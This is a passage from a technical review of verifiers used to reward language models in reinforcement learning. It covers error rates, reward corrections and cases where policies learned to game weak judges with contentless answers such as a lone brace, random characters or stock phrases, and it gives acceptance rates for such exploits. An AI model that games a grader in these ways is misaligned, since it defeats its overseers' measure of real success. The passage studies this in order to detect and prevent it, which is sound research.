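A generative verifier can also produce text that contains no usable verdict. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 44.2% on the balanced set, lower than a program that always gives the same verdict. On the hard set it scored 25.6%, below both the 70.9% for rejecting everything and the 29.1% for accepting everything. Unreadable outputs are a likely cause, although a model that reversed its verdicts would also score this low. In training, unreadable outputs often become false negatives. For example, the judge code in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* counts a test as failed if it cannot read the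 model's verdict. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the rate of invalid outputs along with the two error rates.

All of these models depend heavily on the reference answer. Without it, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on VerifyBench fell from 92.0% to 74.4%, and Qwen3-32B's from 95.8% to 78.9%. A good verifier is therefore mostly good at comparing answers, and offers limited protection when the reference is wrong.

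### Does a more accurate verifier train a better policy?

According to Gupta and Joshi, the xVerify paper found that training with xVerify as the reward improved on training with Math-Verify by only 0.8 points. They do not give the policy, the training problems or the number of runs. On a benchmark of 500 questions, 0.8 points is four questions, so such a gain would be hard to tell from no gain without repeated runs.

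Yan and colleagues tested the connection between verifier accuracy and training results more directly. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems from DeepMath-103K with five different verifiers, then tested the trained models on MATH500, AMC 2023 and Minerva Math. The verifiers were Math-Verify and four general language models. The table combines the verifier models' VerifyBench scores with the training outcomes as Gupta and Joshi summarise them.

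| Verifier | Accuracy on VerifyBench | J on VerifyBench | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.22 | below its starting point |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | below its starting point |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | improved |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 0.90 | improved |

Gupta and Joshi state this as a rule that judges at or below 81% accuracy make the policy worse and those at or above 92% improve it. Yan and colleagues give no such thresholds. The 81% and 92% figures are the scores of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and no verifier used in training scored between them. The main text mentions no repeated runs, and Yan and colleagues caution that randomness in training could change the results.

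The thresholds also cannot apply to verifiers in general. Math-Verify scores 67.0%, well below 81%, yet Huang and colleagues trained good policies with it. Its low score comes mostly from multiple-choice and text answers, which hardly matter for a policy that trains on mathematics. A verifier needs to be accurate on the policy's own responses, and a benchmark with equal numbers of four answer types measures that only roughly.

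Qwen3-1.7B made the policy worse, which is more puzzling. Its J was 0.62, so random errors should have slowed learning without reversing it. Either J was much lower on the policy's responses than on VerifyBench, or the errors were systematic and the policy learned to exploit them. Yan and colleagues say that weak judges introduce substantial bias into the rewards, which fits both explanations, but they acknowledge that their work cannot identify reward hacking.

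The programming experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* shows a large difference between judges as well. The policy, Qwen3 8B, trained with GRPO on 374 short Python problems from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems). Instead of running each unit test, a language model read the code and predicted whether the test would pass. Neither judge had any special training as a verifier. Real unit tests then scored the policies on 90 other problems:

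| Source of the training reward | Runs | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3 | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge | 1 | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 1 | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Real unit tests | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 |

Training with the larger judge improved the policy's best score by 93% as much as training with real tests did, compared with 53% for the smaller judge. With the smaller judge, the policy's score on real tests peaked early and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising, which is consistent with reward hacking. The policy still finished well above its starting point, unlike those trained with weak judges in Yan and colleagues' experiment. Some of the improvement may come from better formatting, because responses without a code block could lose points.

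The gap between the judges is much larger than the spread of 0.010 among the best scores from real tests, but it cannot be attributed to size or accuracy alone. The judges come from different releases, and each graded a different policy's output during training. The smaller judge's lower precision could also partly result from its policy's poor training, because that policy wrote fewer correct programs. Running both judges on the same stored responses would separate these effects.

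### Why better verdicts may add little

These results suggest that a very poor verifier can ruin training, but replacing a decent verifier with a better one often makes little difference. If random errors only slow learning, the main benefit of a better verifier would be reaching a given score in fewer steps, and comparing final scores after a long run would miss most of that benefit.

Another possibility is that the policy learns the format that the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi report, again from the xVerify paper, that policies learned to add \boxed{} to pass Math-Verify. Once a policy does this consistently, xVerify's ability to find unboxed answers is of little use. This observation does not show how much of the expected gain disappeared. Researchers could measure that by grading responses from the start and end of the same run with both verifiers and checking whether the difference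 between the verifiers' false negative rates shrinks.

The training problems may also leave few correct answers to recover. Suppose a policy solves a problem once in five attempts and gets eight attempts. If errors are random, the chance that the verifier accepts no correct rollout is

(1 − 0.2 × (1 − FNR))⁸

This share is 17% with a perfect verifier. It rises to 19% at the 6.5% false negative rate that Huang and colleagues measured for Math-Verify on DeepScaleR, and to 29% at Math-Verify's false negative rate of about 28% on xVerify's main test set. Replacing Math-Verify with a perfect verifier would therefore rescue about two groups in 100 on the cleaner DeepScaleR data, but 12 in 100 on data like xVerify's test set.

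The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Cai and colleagues found no reliable gain from TinyV on DeepScaleR, as the explanation predicts. But Huang and colleagues' hybrid gained slightly more on DeepScaleR than on Skywork-OR1, where the rules reject about twice the share of correct answers. If the explanation were right, the gain should have been larger on Skywork-OR1, although the difference is too small to be conclusive from single runs. No experiment so far has isolated this effect by changing only how hard the answers are to check.

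The program that grades the benchmarks may make the same mistakes as the training checker and so understate the gain, as may have happened with TinyV. It did not understate the gain from Huang and colleagues' hybrid, whose lead shrank when GPT-4o did the grading. The choice of grader can also affect comparisons between papers. Gupta and Joshi note that one training method that uses no verifier received different scores in two papers that used different graders.

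## False positives that grow as the model trains

The error rates so far were measured on fixed sets of responses, but a policy in training adapts its responses to the verifier. One of Huang and colleagues' verifiers became more accurate on a fixed test set, but training on its verdicts ruined the policy. Their revised paper, *From Accuracy to Robustness*, describes that run, repeats it on other problems and tests possible causes.

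### A verifier that improved on the test and failed in training

Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B by fine-tuning the 1.5B DeepSeek model on about 20,000 of its own verdicts. The 32B DeepSeek model first generated eight responses to each of 1,000 DeepScaleR problems, and GPT-4o labelled them. The 1.5B model then generated several verdicts on each response. The researchers removed duplicates and verdicts that did not match GPT-4o's labels.

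On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, with almost no change in the estimated false positive rate. On DeepScaleR, the hybrid verifier had a precision of 0.986 with the original model and 0.983 with the fine-tuned one. These figures give no sign that either model would fail in training.

For about 450 steps, the reward from the fine-tuned hybrid stayed close to the oracle reward from GPT-4o. Then the training reward surged, the oracle reward fell steeply and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The published score of 55.6 hides the collapse because it comes from the run's best checkpoint. Two repeats on other problems also ended in reward hacking:

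| Training problems | Test | Rules alone | Hybrid with general-verifier | Hybrid with fine-tuned verifier | Rewards diverge at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | average of mathematics benchmarks | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 | step 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 | average of mathematics benchmarks | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | step 400 |
| General science | GPQA-Diamond | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | step 200 |

In general science, the policy scored slightly lower than the 36.4 it had before any training, although that difference is only one question. The training reward there exceeded the oracle reward by about 0.2. If GPT-4o's verdicts are right and p is the share of correct rollouts, the gap is

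training reward − oracle reward = (1 − p) · FPR − p · FNR

A gap of 0.2 therefore requires a false positive rate of at least 20%, or at least 33% if 40% of rollouts were correct.

Most of the answers that exploited the verifier were either a single symbol or a long string of random characters. In one example, the reference answer is 0.3 and the policy's answer is just an opening brace. The verifier's written reasoning treats the brace as a set containing 0.3, a value that appears only in the reference answer, and concludes that the two are equivalent. In another example, the verifier copies out the random characters and declares them equivalent to the reference answer without giving a reason.

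The measured rate did not predict this because it describes a different mixture of wrong answers. Suppose a share s of the wrong responses has no content, and the verifier accepts these at rate a and ordinary wrong answers at rate b. Then

FPR = s · a + (1 − s) · b

In a test set of honest attempts, s is close to zero and the measured false positive rate is b. If a is larger than b, training can raise s, which raises the false positive rate towards a even though the verifier has not changed.

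False positives can also grow during training when a judge grades open-ended answers against a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models unanimously rejected. Under a weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under a stronger judge, it showed no upward trend.

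### Testing verifiers with contentless answers

Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of contentless answer, including single symbols, random text and bare assertions that the answer is correct. They paired an example of each kind with each of 471 DeepScaleR problems and counted how often various verifiers accepted these answers.

| Verifier | Type | Average acceptance over 13 kinds | Highest acceptance for one kind |
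|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | generative | 23.7% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | generative | 12.0% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | generative | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | generative | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | generative, trained to verify | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| general-verifier | generative, trained to verify | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | discriminative, trained to verify | 0.1% | 0.4% |
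| xVerify-3B-Ia | discriminative, trained to verify | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Larger models usually accepted fewer of these answers, but Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6% of one kind that the 14B and 72B models in the same family always rejected. Models specialised in mathematics accepted more of these answers than general models of the same size, so skill at solving problems does not stop a verifier from accepting them.

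Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for xVerify's low rates. A generative verifier writes text before its verdict, and the answer under review can steer that text, whereas a discriminative verifier writes no such text. Training on verdicts alone may also teach a model to ignore style. Both explanations are plausible, but the only discriminative verifiers in the test come from one family with the same training data, so the data may also explain the low rates. The data include responses that are irrelevant to the question and labelled wrong, whereas the fine-tuned DeepSeek verifier learned only from a strong model's attempts to solve problems. Training one model on the same examples with and without written reasoning would show how much of the difference is due to the output format.

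Later work found the same weakness in larger judges. Gupta and Joshi report that, on average, Llama-3-70B accepted lone symbols and generic opening phrases as correct 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. They also report that after training against one susceptible judge, 94% of the policy's outputs were the same stock phrase. With another judge, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

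GPT-4o's false positive rate also matters for the oracle reward, because comparing the two rewards cannot reveal an error when both the verifier and GPT-4o wrongly accept an answer. In the hacked runs, GPT-4o rejected enough of the contentless answers to reveal the problem.

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy on DeepScaleR with xVerify-3B-Ia as the second verifier. Between steps 50 and 550, the training reward rose from 0.43 to 0.56 and never exceeded the oracle reward by more than 0.004 at the seven checkpoints they list. The policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.9% to 21.7%, about the same as the 20.4% from the hybrid with the untrained DeepSeek model. Such a small reward gap could still result from false positives and false negatives cancelling out, but not from an exploit as widespread as the earlier ones. However, the listed checkpoints end only about 100 steps after the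 fine-tuned verifier failed on the same problems, and there is only one run with each verifier.

### What the probes predict

The probe results are a poor guide to which verifiers a policy will exploit. General-verifier accepted more than a fifth of the answers of two kinds, yet the policies trained with it showed no sign of reward hacking on any of the three problem collections. The comparison is even less clear for the two kinds of answer that the policy exploited in training:

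| Verifier | Accepted lone symbols | Accepted random text | Reward hacking on DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 20.8% | no |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5% | 10.6% | yes |
| general-verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | no |

Fine-tuning made the DeepSeek model slightly more likely to accept symbols but half as likely to accept random text. With the two combined, the original model was as vulnerable as the fine-tuned one.

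Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was too weak to exploit the original model. But the same policy exploited the fine-tuned one, so weakness alone cannot explain the difference. The prompts may have contributed, because the one for untrained verifiers includes an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings, and the one in the hacked examples does not. This is probably not the whole explanation either, because general-verifier seems to have received the prompt without that instruction, and its policy did not exploit the verifier.

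Chance may also have contributed. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with planted errors, as Gupta and Joshi summarise them, the damage depended on how much more reward the exploit earned than the policy's other responses, multiplied by how often the policy produced it at the start. A probe measures neither factor directly. A symbol that the verifier accepts 30% of the time earns more reward than a genuine attempt only on problems that the policy solves less than 30% of the time, and the policy cannot learn to use a symbol it never produces. If the policy rarely produces the symbol, when it finds the exploit depends on chance, and a repeat of the run might end differently.

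The averages also hide the worst cases. Huang and colleagues used six symbols and chose one at random for each problem. A verifier that always accepted one symbol and never the other five would accept symbols only about 17% of the time, but a policy that learned to give the accepted symbol would earn the full reward every time. Reporting the highest acceptance rate for any single answer would be more useful than reporting the average for each kind of answer.

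Passing a probe also doesn't guarantee that a verifier is safe. Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, that withstood deliberate attacks but was still reward-hacked in training. In another study, researchers fine-tuned judges to reject known exploits. This prevented the collapses they had seen before, but another search found new exploits that these judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

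Wrong answers can also become harder to detect even when the model isn't exploiting the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a verifier without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong responses from weak models and 83% from strong ones. That test took place outside reinforcement learning. A verifier with a reference answer should be less vulnerable, since even a persuasive wrong answer differs from the reference.

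### Why the training record is not enough

An oracle costs money, but the proof by Moya and colleagues described earlier shows that a team cannot, in general, find accepted wrong answers from the records of the training run alone. The records would be the same whichever accepted responses were correct.

The same reasoning shows that a monitor cannot guarantee the right label for any particular accepted answer, even when it is given that some are wrong. For each accepted answer, some set of labels consistent with the record makes the monitor wrong at least half the time. The reasoning also shows that no adjustment based only on the record is guaranteed to make accepted wrong answers rarer without also making correct ones rarer. If the "correct" and "wrong" labels were swapped, the record would be the same, but the adjustment would have the opposite of its intended effect. The same limit applies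 to a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

The proofs assume that the verifier, the true labels and the mix of problems stay fixed, and that the verifier accepts every correct response. Allowing the verifier to reject some correct responses does not help, because it adds possible labels without ruling out any of the old ones.

Moya and colleagues rule out a strong guarantee, one that must hold for every set of labels consistent with the record. In practice, people know something about the task, which excludes many of the labels that the proofs consider. For example, anyone who reads a rollout whose whole answer is a brace knows that it is wrong. The theorem shows that no one can identify an accepted wrong answer from rewards, probabilities and gradients without some knowledge of what a correct answer looks like. It does not show that the hacking in Huang and colleagues'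 runs was invisible in the logs.

Moya and colleagues also analyse when accepted wrong answers grow, under the further assumption that training follows the exact gradient in continuous time. In their simplest example, a problem has one correct response, one wrong response that the verifier accepts, and one that it rejects. Let p_G be the probability of the correct response and p_H that of the accepted wrong one. The odds between them change at the rate

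d/dt log(p_H / p_G) = (1 − p_G − p_H)(p_H − p_G)

When the verifier accepts both a correct answer and an exploit, training makes the more common of the two increasingly common relative to the other, although both earn the same reward. If the policy almost never solves a problem, even a rare exploit can be more common than the correct answer. Moya and colleagues caution that large models may not follow this pattern, because an update for one response also changes the probabilities of others.

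### What outside labels change

Labels from outside the verifier can distinguish correct answers from the wrong ones it accepts. Moya and colleagues use the term "audit" for a reliable check of whether an accepted response is correct. Their method uses the audited mistakes to find a change to the policy that makes accepted wrong answers less likely. It then removes the part of that change that would slow the growth of the overall acceptance rate. Under their assumptions, any probability this correction takes from accepted wrong answers goes to correct ones. The formal guarantee requires audits to cover every accepted wrong answer the policy produces, although partial coverage can work if the audited mistakes resemble the rest.

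One experiment tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B with a task in which the model replaces digits according to given rules. The verifier checks only the last two digits, and each prompt contains a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct responses was 97.2% with audits of every accepted response and 95.2% with audits of a random quarter of them.

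This was an easy test for the audits because the researchers had planted a single exploit and taught it to the model before reinforcement learning began. The audits therefore found many examples immediately. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses would also be a lot of work in a realistic run. Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 rollouts per step, so if the verifier accepted half, a team would need about 1,000 audits per step. Auditing fewer responses could miss an exploit while it is still rare, which is when correcting it would help most.

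A team could instead use the trusted judge's score as the reward in some training steps. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues did this every tenth step, policies that would otherwise have stopped improving learned slowly. Preventing a collapse required using the trusted judge every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the exploit.

### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact oracle

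GPT-4o can be wrong, which limits any experiment that uses it as the oracle. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the true reward of every rollout. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request from an AI agent. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the intent. These have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough that the program can find the smallest sets of features that determine the decision regardless of the other features' values. The true reward is the F1 score of the features the model cites, with deductions for excessive length or stating the wrong decision.

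The researchers built seven kinds of verifier, each with one deliberate fault, and trained a four-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. Before this training, they measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The model's true reward before this training was 0.731. The table shows results for most of the verifiers, with two values where there were two runs.

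| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Verifier's own reward at the end | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Ignores superfluous features | 0.132 | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
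| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.456 | 0.641 |
| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.961, 0.975 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The first two flawed verifiers in the table are optimistic, meaning they overrate explanations on average. The model learned to exploit both by citing unnecessary features, for example eight when only three determined the decision. Adding a feature can never make the cited set insufficient, so these verifiers do not penalize padding. The reported reward was nearly perfect even though the true reward fell. Random misreading lowered the true reward about as much, but the reported reward was also low, so an engineer could have seen that something was wrong.

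The verifier that checked only the decision had the highest selection error but did less damage than the optimistic verifiers. Almost every rollout stated the decision correctly and received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. A verifier missing one access rule did no measurable harm, and neither did a language model that judged which features an explanation cited. Both had low selection errors, so they usually gave the better explanation a higher score, even when the scores were inaccurate.

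Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the damage, measured against training with the exact reward, as

damage ≈ β · s · u

where s is the selection error on the training tasks and u is the share of steps in which the rewards within a group differ. They estimated β at 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, but they fitted these values after the runs. In a second implementation, with other software and two different models, optimistic verifiers again did more damage for the same selection error, but both values of β were much smaller. The verifier that checked only whether the cited features settled the decision did damage in all ten further runs, and in seven of them by more than two standard errors. The damage was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations that the researchers tested accounted for the difference.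 Their audit therefore predicts what kind of failure to expect better than how severe it will be.

A further experiment supports Huang and colleagues' idea that stronger policies find more exploits. When Phi-3.5-mini started training with a true reward of 0.672, the damage was 0.017, too small to distinguish from zero. When more preparatory training raised the starting reward to 0.764, the damage was 0.087. A verifier that seems safe with a weak policy may therefore fail with a stronger one.

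Arunkumar and colleagues describe verifiers for mathematics and code as exact, but the audits in earlier sections contradict this, so their method could apply there too. Their audit was more informative than Huang and colleagues' labelled test because it included padded explanations, the kind the model later learned to write. They knew what to include because they had designed the faults themselves, whereas anyone auditing a real verifier has to guess the exploit before the policy finds it.

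## Weighing the two kinds of error and correcting the reward for them

Once a team knows a verifier's two error rates, it can use them to choose between verifiers or to adjust the reward during training. Both uses depend on dividing the error counts by the right totals. Cai and colleagues checked two verifiers on 500 answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, gave to the MATH500 problems:

| Verifier | False negatives | False positives | Right verdicts |
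|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 | 0 | 448 |
| Language model | 81 | 168 | 251 |

### A verifier with a J near zero

As percentages, the language model's errors are 16.2% and 33.6%. Cai and colleagues call these marginal rates, meaning shares of all 500 responses. Gupta and Joshi repeat them without that qualification, and a reader who took them for the two error rates would calculate a J of 0.50. The real value is close to zero. If c of the 500 responses are correct and both counts come from the same responses, then

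J = 1 − 81/c − 168/(500 − c)

J is highest when c is about 205, where it is only 0.035. The same base model scores 52.0% on MATH500 in the paper's main results. At that accuracy, 260 responses would be correct, and the language model would have a false negative rate of 31%, a false positive rate of 70%, and a J of −0.01. The rule-based checker, with a false negative rate of 20% and no false positives, would have a J of 0.80.

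An example printed in the paper shows how poor the language model's verdicts could be. The problem was to compute an alternating sum, which equals −50, and the language model accepted a response that consisted of a garbled copy of the question followed by a long row of empty boxes. One possible reason is that the language-model verifier, as the paper describes it, receives the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. Yan and colleagues found that even good verifiers become much less accurate without a reference answer. A trained policy would probably produce fewer empty boxes than a base model, so J could be higher later in training.

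The rule-based figure may not apply to training either. In the false negative that Cai and colleagues print, the checker rejected 0.028672 because the reference was written as 448/15625, which is the same number. They say their training checker tests numeric equivalence, so it should accept that answer.

### The backward correction

If J is well above zero, arithmetic can remove the errors from the average reward. For random errors, the average observed reward is FPR + J · r*, where r* is the true reward. Cai and colleagues solve this for r* and replace the observed reward r with

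r̂ = (r − FPR) / J

At a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 14%, J is 0.85. An accepted response then earns 0.99/0.85, or about 1.16, and a rejected one earns −0.01/0.85, or about −0.01. Since the verifier accepts 86% of correct responses and 1% of incorrect ones, their average rewards are

correct: 0.86 × 1.165 + 0.14 × (−0.012) ≈ 1

incorrect: 0.01 × 1.165 + 0.99 × (−0.012) ≈ 0

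The corrected rewards equal the true rewards only on average. A correct response that the checker rejects, for example, still earns −0.01. The two possible rewards differ by 1/J, so the corrected rewards vary more as J shrinks. For the language model in the audit, even with the most favourable split of correct and incorrect responses, an accepted response would earn 12.2 and a rejected one −16.1. A correct response would still earn 1 on average, but the policy would need a very large number of rollouts to learn from rewards that vary this much.

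The backward correction also requires both error rates, and the false positive rate is often hard to estimate.

### Why the forward correction needs only one rate

The forward correction gives each response a coefficient that takes the place of its advantage:

w = r − (1 − FNR)

With a false negative rate (FNR) of 14%, a response gets a coefficient of 0.14 if the verifier accepts it and −0.86 if the verifier rejects it. The verifier accepts correct responses with probability 1 − FNR, so their average coefficient is zero. It accepts incorrect responses with probability FPR, so their average is FPR − (1 − FNR), which equals −J.

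On average, then, the update penalizes incorrect responses and neither rewards nor penalizes correct ones. Because probabilities sum to one, this has the same effect as rewarding correct responses. Cai and colleagues prove that the expected update is J times the update that true rewards would give. The false positive rate affects only the size of the update, which engineers can adjust through the learning rate.

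The same argument implies that even the false negative rate is not strictly necessary. Subtracting any constant from every reward leaves the expected update unchanged, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The choice of 1 − FNR matters only because real training uses finite batches and limits the size of each step. A constant near the average reward usually makes updates from finite batches less noisy, but 0.86 is far from that average on a problem the policy rarely solves.

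### Why both corrections bypass group normalisation

Both corrections only rescale and shift the observed reward, so GRPO's normalisation would cancel them. If the verifier accepts two of the eight answers in a group, the backward-corrected rewards of 1.16 and −0.01 produce advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as the original rewards of 1 and 0.

Gupta and Joshi say the corrections come after group normalisation, but in the implementation Cai and colleagues describe, the corrected coefficients replace the normalised advantages. The backward version subtracts the average corrected reward of the other rollouts in the group, then divides by a fixed or slowly changing number. The forward version does not subtract a group average.

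Unlike an ordinary GRPO run, a corrected run therefore uses the error rates and drops the normalisation. For the group with two acceptances, the backward version gives coefficients of about 1.01 and −0.34, compared with 0.86 and −0.29 from the same formula without the correction. The correction makes every coefficient 18% larger and changes nothing else. A higher learning rate would do almost the same, except that the correction also strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Cai and colleagues give that penalty a weight of only 0.001, and their optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels constant changes in the size of the gradient anyway.

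The main comparisons do not include a run that trains on uncorrected rewards with the same changes to the normalisation. Some or all of the measured gains could therefore come from dropping the normalisation rather than from using the error rates.

### Estimating the false negative rate by appeal

The false negative rate changes as the policy changes, so Cai and colleagues estimate it during training. The rule-based checker grades every rollout, and each rejected one has a 10% chance of an appeal to TinyV. Dividing the number of successful appeals by 0.1 gives an estimate of all the false negatives in the batch, here called F. If every accepted response is correct, then

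estimated FNR = F / (F + number accepted)

Suppose the checker accepts 424 of 1,024 rollouts and rejects 600. About 60 of the rejected rollouts, or one in ten, go to TinyV. If TinyV approves seven of them, F, the estimated number of wrongly rejected rollouts, is 70, and the estimated false negative rate is 70/(424 + 70), or 14%. Chance alone would move this estimate by four or five percentage points from one step to the next, so the method uses a moving average that gives 90% of the weight to the previous value.

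In one run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the procedure needed only 8,255 calls to TinyV, or 9.3% of all rollouts. But it counts every answer TinyV approved as correct, and the published statistics suggest that many were wrong. TinyV approved 27.5% of the appeals. If one rejection in ten led to an appeal, the checker must have rejected about 93% of all rollouts. The formula then gives a false negative rate of about 78%. Huang and colleagues measured 6.5% for the Hugging Face checker on problems from the same collection, although with a much stronger model.

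A true rate of 78% is hard to believe for a checker that compares numbers. If the true rate was 20%, TinyV must have approved at least a quarter of the wrong answers it checked. In the run that used appeals without the forward correction, the same calculation gives at least 18%. These rough inferences from totals give some indication of TinyV's false positive rate, which Xu and colleagues did not report. False positives at these rates would also explain why adding TinyV's approvals to the reward lowered the scores of three of the four models.

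The forward correction can work with such a bad estimate because it uses the rate only to choose the constant. At a rate of 78%, accepted responses get 0.78 and rejected ones get −0.22, and the expected update still points in the right direction.

### Gains with real verifiers

Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction in the same DeepScaleR experiment in which TinyV's approvals alone mostly lowered scores. The results are again averages over six benchmarks and five seeds. The first four score columns are for a single attempt, and the last two give the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

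| Policy | Untrained | Language-model judge | Rules alone | Rules, appeals and forward correction | Rules alone, eight attempts | With correction, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 27.0 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 49.6 | 50.8 | 53.2 | 66.2 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 8.7 | 15.9 | 17.3 | 27.7 | 26.8 |
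| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 29.6 | 41.1 | 43.1 | 53.3 | 54.6 |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points to the single-attempt averages. Gupta and Joshi give a range of 1.2 to 2.8 points, which does not match the current tables. A gain of 2.8 points appears in a separate comparison with Math-Verify, but the description of that experiment mentions injected errors.

With eight attempts, two models improved and two got slightly worse. The single-attempt gains also varied across benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the gain came from the two AIME competitions, where scores rose by more than five points each, while scores on MATH500 and Minerva Math fell by about one point. Using five seeds makes these results more reliable than most in this literature, but they don't show what caused the gains.

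Training with the language-model judge worked less well than training with the rules for every model, and it left Llama below its starting point, roughly as expected from a verifier with a low J. The other three models still improved, which would not happen with a J of zero if errors were random. Perhaps the judge was more accurate on the training problems than in the MATH500 audit, or training with it taught the models to finish with a proper answer.

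El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the error rates from a labelled calibration set instead of by appeal. One of their verifiers, AceMath-7B-RM, had a false positive rate of 2.0% and a false negative rate of 39.2%, which gives a J of 0.59. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting for measured rates raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points with such reward models. But the incorrect answers in the calibration set were artificial corruptions of correct ones, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot. The training set-up also lacked clipping, GRPO's usual limit on how far one update can move the policy. In a short test with injected errors, restoring clipping raised the uncorrected score by about six points, so the correction might raise scores by less in a standard set-up.

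The correction produces larger gains when errors are injected. In one test, Cai and colleagues set the false positive rate to 20% and the false negative rate to 5% or 45%, depending on the format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3 to 17.6 without correction and rose to 31.9 with the forward correction. J was positive for both formats, so the theory of random errors does not explain why the uncorrected run ended below its starting point. Other researchers have found much less damage from noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports that inverting every test result for up to 20% of groups lowered scores by less than one point on average, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. An earlier version of that paper left the results of Cai and colleagues out of its discussion because they did not align with other work. If the uncorrected run was unusually weak, this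 test makes the correction look better than it would elsewhere.

### Errors that strike a whole group

Both corrections use one average error rate for all problems, but real checkers tend to fail repeatedly on the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a second study by Xin, which found an intraclass correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight rollouts of the same problem. This measure is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the checker fails on either all or none of each problem's rollouts. Some of the correlation may reflect how hard each problem is.

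Such a correlation makes the checker much more likely to reject every correct rollout for a problem. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct and the average false negative rate is 14%. If errors are independent, the checker rejects all four only 0.04% of the time. If the error rate instead varies by problem, with a correlation of 0.53 in a beta-binomial model, it rejects all four about 5% of the time.

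Neither correction can help with these problems, because all their rollouts still receive the same reward. If a checker rejects every answer on one problem in ten and is otherwise perfect, the backward correction only multiplies the reward by 1.11 on the other nine, which need no correction. A hybrid verifier can help more with the problems where the checker rejects every answer.

Cai and colleagues show that when a verifier's errors depend on the response, the update contains an extra term, the covariance between the coefficient and the direction of the update among equally correct responses. If a stock phrase makes the verifier accept wrong answers, this term makes the phrase more probable, and knowing the average error rates is not enough to remove it. According to Gupta and Joshi, neither research group has tested its method against false positives that a policy can exploit, and the forward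 correction also failed when the reference answers were wrong.

### Precision or J

Without a reliable correction, the choice of verifier matters more, and researchers disagree about how to choose one. An earlier version of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* recommended moderate accuracy with high precision. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Rad and colleagues recommend maximising J instead of precision alone, although they also found that false positives did more harm than false negatives at equal J.

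The two recommendations can favour different verifiers. The table compares a verifier with AceMath-7B-RM's error rates (2.0% false positives, 39.2% false negatives) to a hypothetical lenient one (10% false positives, 5% false negatives, J of 0.85). For GRPO with random errors, the share of the learning signal that remains is J · σ/σ̃.

| Share of problem's rollouts that are correct | Precision, strict | Precision, lenient | Signal left, strict | Signal left, lenient |
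|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38% | 16% | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 88% | 70% | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 99% | 97% | 0.47 | 0.82 |

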